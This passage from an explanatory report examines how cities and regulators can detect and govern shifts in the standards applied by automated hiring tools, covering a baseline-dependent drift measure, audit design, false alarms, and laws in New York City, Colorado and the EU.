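The estimate is right only if the two cities' rates would have moved in parallel without the model. Records from several earlier years can show whether they moved in parallel before. A city that buys early may be short of staff or already keen to standardise its hiring, so its rates might have changed anyway. The first city can also affect its neighbour. People with career breaks may give up on the first city and apply to the neighbour, which changes the neighbour's pool of applicants. If the neighbour's officers hear that career breaks now count against people, they may start judging applicants the same way. The comparison would then understate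 the effect.

Once nearly every city uses the same supplier, no late adopters remain to compare with. A government that plans to introduce a tool in many offices could choose the order at random and keep records from all of them, which would make the comparison much more reliable at little extra cost.

### A drift measure with the system as its own baseline

Engineers have proposed automatic ways to monitor such changes. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, describes a framework in which a system's owners continuously measure its fairness and step in if it moves too far. One of its measures is

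*D_f*(*t*) = *d*(*P*ₜ(*y* | *x*, *g*), *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *g*)).

Here *P*ₜ(*y* | *x*, *g*) is the probability, at time *t*, that the system predicts outcome *y* for a person with record *x* and demographic group *g*. *P*₀ is the same distribution at baseline, and *d* measures the distance between the two. The owners act when *D_f*(*t*) exceeds a threshold, *τ_f*, which a governing body sets and reviews.

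The measure compares predictions for people with the same record, so a change in who applies doesn't count as drift. It would work well for Weston, the invented city where six updates gradually moved the standard, as long as nobody reset the baseline after each update. If eight updates each cut the shortlisting rate by 2 points and the alarm threshold is 3 points, comparing each version with the previous one never raises an alarm, even though the rate falls by 16 points in total.

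But the measure can't detect a shift that happens when the system first goes into use. At that moment,

*D_f*(0) = *d*(*P*₀, *P*₀) = 0.

If the model stays the same, *P*ₜ equals *P*₀ and the measure remains at zero. A model that shortlisted 24% of applicants with career breaks from its first day would get a perfect score of zero, because the formula doesn't include the officers' rate of 40%. A frozen model would also score zero even if society changed.

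The first problem has a simple remedy if the city saved the officers' decisions. The city can measure *d*(*P*ₜ, *H*) instead, where *H* is the distribution of those decisions. It still has to choose *d* carefully. One of the measures Basir suggests is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, in bits, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For shortlisting rates of 40% and 24%, it is only about 0.02. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore allow the group's chances to fall by two fifths, though it might sound strict to a councillor. A threshold in percentage points is easier to debate.

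Another measure in the framework, which doesn't depend on a baseline, is the share of decisions that a person meaningfully reviewed or could have overridden. One of Basir's examples requires at least 80%. If no one in the city reads the 53.5% of applications that the model rejects, the share is at most 46.5%, which would raise an alarm on the first day. The city would learn that people had stopped deciding those applications, but not how the standard had changed.

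### Telling drift from conversion and layering

The right response depends on what kind of change has occurred. In *From metaphors to measures*, Rocco and Thurston (2013) complained that political scientists had described drift, conversion and layering without clear empirical indicators to tell them apart. They proposed such indicators for several kinds of gradual change and checked them against existing studies in political economy.

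Their cases involve institutions rather than models, but the city's tests can serve the same purpose. The table applies the three definitions to a screening model.

| | Written rules | Model's decisions on the fixed files | Gap between the model and people who decide without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Unchanged | Unchanged | Grows as society changes |
| Conversion | Unchanged | Change | Appears with a new model or update |
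| Layering | A new rule joins the old ones | Change where the new rule applies | Small, if people apply the new rule too |

If the city finds drift, it needs to decide whether its standard is out of date. If it finds something like conversion, it needs to ask which update caused the change and who approved it. A model that the supplier retrains every year on old ratings can show both patterns at once. The tests can't distinguish a deliberate conversion from an accidental one, because the decisions look the same either way, so the city needs documents to tell which it was.

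### Finding out who authorised a change

The department should first find out when the change happened by running the fixed files through each stored version of the model. If the results for career breaks shift between versions 3 and 4, the department can look for a decision that explains the shift.

Part of the change may be legitimate. Suppose the council voted in year 3 to require a recent safety certificate for some jobs, and fewer people with career breaks have one. The department asks officers to decide the 200 files again under the new requirement, and they shortlist 70 people instead of 80, so the vote explains 5 of the 16 points. The department still has to account for the other 11. A court ruling or an amended regulation could also explain part of a change.

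The document has to show that a body with authority over merit considered the effect, so a signed contract for version 4 isn't enough. A memo the head of personnel writes after the alarm may be a good argument for keeping the new standard, but it can't show that anyone chose that standard.

This search is much easier if the department keeps a register that records, for each version, what the update did to the fixed files, who saw the result and who approved it. Without a register, a missing document proves little, since small offices settle many things in conversation.

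### False alarms

A city that monitors many groups will often detect changes that haven't happened. If it checks 20 groups a year and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, assuming the checks are independent. After a few such years, staff will probably stop taking alarms seriously. The city could reduce the chance of a false alarm to 0.25% per check, which would lower the yearly chance to about 5%, but it would then miss more real changes.

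A second test on new data is usually better. Suppose 5 of 100 checks involve a real change, and the test detects 80% of real changes. The first round produces 4 correct alarms and about 5 false ones. If the department retests those 9 on a fresh sample, about 3 correct alarms and almost no false ones remain.

The city should also decide beforehand how large a change matters. With 100,000 applicants, a half-point difference can be statistically significant but too small to report to the council. The city should also list the groups it will check beforehand, because a search through hundreds of combinations will find some that have changed by chance. That list might leave out a group nobody thought to check, such as applicants with career breaks. To find such groups, an analyst can search half of the files for unexpected patterns, then test those patterns on the other half.

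In Basir's framework, some responses start automatically when a measure crosses its threshold, and these can include restoring the previous version of the system. That makes sense for a technical fault, but when a norm has moved, it could change the standard again without anyone deciding to. It also couldn't bring back the officers' standard, because the previous version is only an earlier model.

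### New York City's hiring audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, 2023). The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group and compares the rates as the four-fifths rule does, but the law doesn't set a pass mark.

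A series of yearly audits could be a useful record of a changing standard. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023, when the law took effect, to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, but the series was hard to use. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by one in 2024. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Some new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. Without version numbers, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a changed ratio came from a changed tool.

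The figures may not describe the employer, because auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Demographic data are often missing too, and 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 women, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of them the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, but even a much narrower range could hide a fall of 5 percentage points from one year to the next.

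For tools that give scores, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the sample's median. By definition, about half of all applicants do so every year. If an update took ten points off everyone's score and an employer kept its cut-off at 70, fewer people would get interviews, but the audit's figures would not change.

The audits could reveal a growing gap between men and women, or between racial groups, at an employer that used its own data and kept its old reports. They wouldn't reveal the invented city's change unless it also affected one of those groups, because the law doesn't cover career breaks. The audits also don't compare the tool with the people who made the decisions before it, so a shift on the tool's first day would look like the normal standard.

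Enforcement has been weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a State Comptroller review from December 2025. The department responsible for enforcement had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Three quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. Better enforcement would produce more complete audits, but they would still lack a baseline from before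 the software was used.

### Colorado's law from January 2027

Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, focuses more on the individual applicant. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces an earlier AI law that the state never implemented. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the new law as narrower than its predecessor.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, insurance, housing and public benefits. According to a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), organisations that use such a tool must keep records and tell people about it beforehand. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must explain the decision and the tool's part in it, and tell the person how to ask for a "meaningful human review". People can also have incorrect data put right.

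This would be an improvement for the woman who cared for her father. She would learn that a model had helped to reject her, and an officer might read her covering letter. The reviews could also help detect a changed standard. If officers overturned 40% of the contested rejections of people with career breaks and 10% of the others, the department would have good reason to suspect that the model treated career breaks differently from its staff. However, the people who ask for a review may not be typical, and none of the duties that 葉 lists requires an employer to add up the results or compare them with decisions from before the tool.

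Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 an organisation generally has 60 days to correct a violation. The US Chamber of Commerce, which wants lighter rules, quotes the state's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A standard that moved without anyone intending it would be a low priority under that plan, and may not violate the law at all.

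### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires monitoring of high-risk systems, which include many tools for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. As adopted in 2024, Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it, following the provider's instructions.

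In 2026 the EU postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, so providers still don't know in detail what they will have to measure.

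This monitoring could catch a model that became less accurate after an update or began to make more mistakes about one group. But it has the same gap as Basir's measure. The provider checks its system against the Act's requirements and its own documentation, and usually has no record of how a customer's staff made decisions before the customer bought the system. A model could meet every requirement and still be much stricter about career breaks than the officers it replaced.

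The Act also generally requires users to keep a system's logs for at least six months. An employer that deleted them after six months would have no logs from year 2 to compare with those from year 4. Employers that haven't yet automated their hiring can still save a baseline, though the Act doesn't require it.

### Who could do the monitoring

The city's personnel department has the files and could run most of these tests, but it would be checking a product it bought. The supplier can compare versions of the model across all its customers, but it has a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong. Outside auditors may depend on the companies they assess. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

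A public audit office or ombudsman seems the best choice to check public employers. Such bodies don't buy the software, and they can often demand records and report to elected representatives. New York's Comptroller found problems that the responsible department had missed, and Australia's Ombudsman documented how software went on cancelling benefits after Parliament had changed the rule. But an audit office can only check systems it knows about, and a state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to declare their own AI tools (City & State New York, 2026).

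For private employers, a regulator would need to collect the evidence in one place. Gerchick's six-person team spent hundreds of hours gathering less than two years of audits. They recommend that employers send each audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish it and keep old audits online. They also recommend that every audit include the tool's version number and date of first use. A carers' group or a journalist could then compare one year with another.

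Groups that represent affected people can also help before monitoring starts, by identifying which applicants to look at. A carers' group, for example, would probably be quick to mention career breaks, which a statistician might never think of. Basir proposes a council of people from the affected communities who would report harms to the system's governing board.

### What should go back to a public vote

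The invented city's council should have to vote if the model treats a describable kind of application differently from the baseline by more than a margin set beforehand, say 5 percentage points. A second sample should also confirm the difference, and the search for documents should find no authorised decision behind it. The fall from 40% to 24% on the fixed files would qualify. A frozen model would also qualify if officers who decided without it shortlisted people with career breaks at a rate more than 5 percentage points higher than the model did.

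The city should measure the difference from the last standard that a public body chose, or from the officers' practice if no body ever chose one. If it measured from the previous year, a supplier could move the standard any distance in small steps. A change in survey answers alone shouldn't force a vote, because a council has no authority over what residents believe, but it may be a good reason for a debate.

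Some councillors may prefer not to discuss the matter, which would leave the model's standard in force by default. To prevent this, the council could decide in advance that if it hasn't voted within six months, officers will read every application with a career break. That would be about 2,500 files a year, which would give the department a reason to put the question on the agenda.

The new standard may be better than the old one, so councillors could vote to keep it. They could also restore the old one, or let applicants explain a career break to an officer. They would need evidence they can use, such as a count showing that, of 200 people with career breaks, the officers shortlisted 80 and the model shortlists 48. Whatever they choose, the department should save a new set of files decided under that standard, because the next auditor will also need a baseline.
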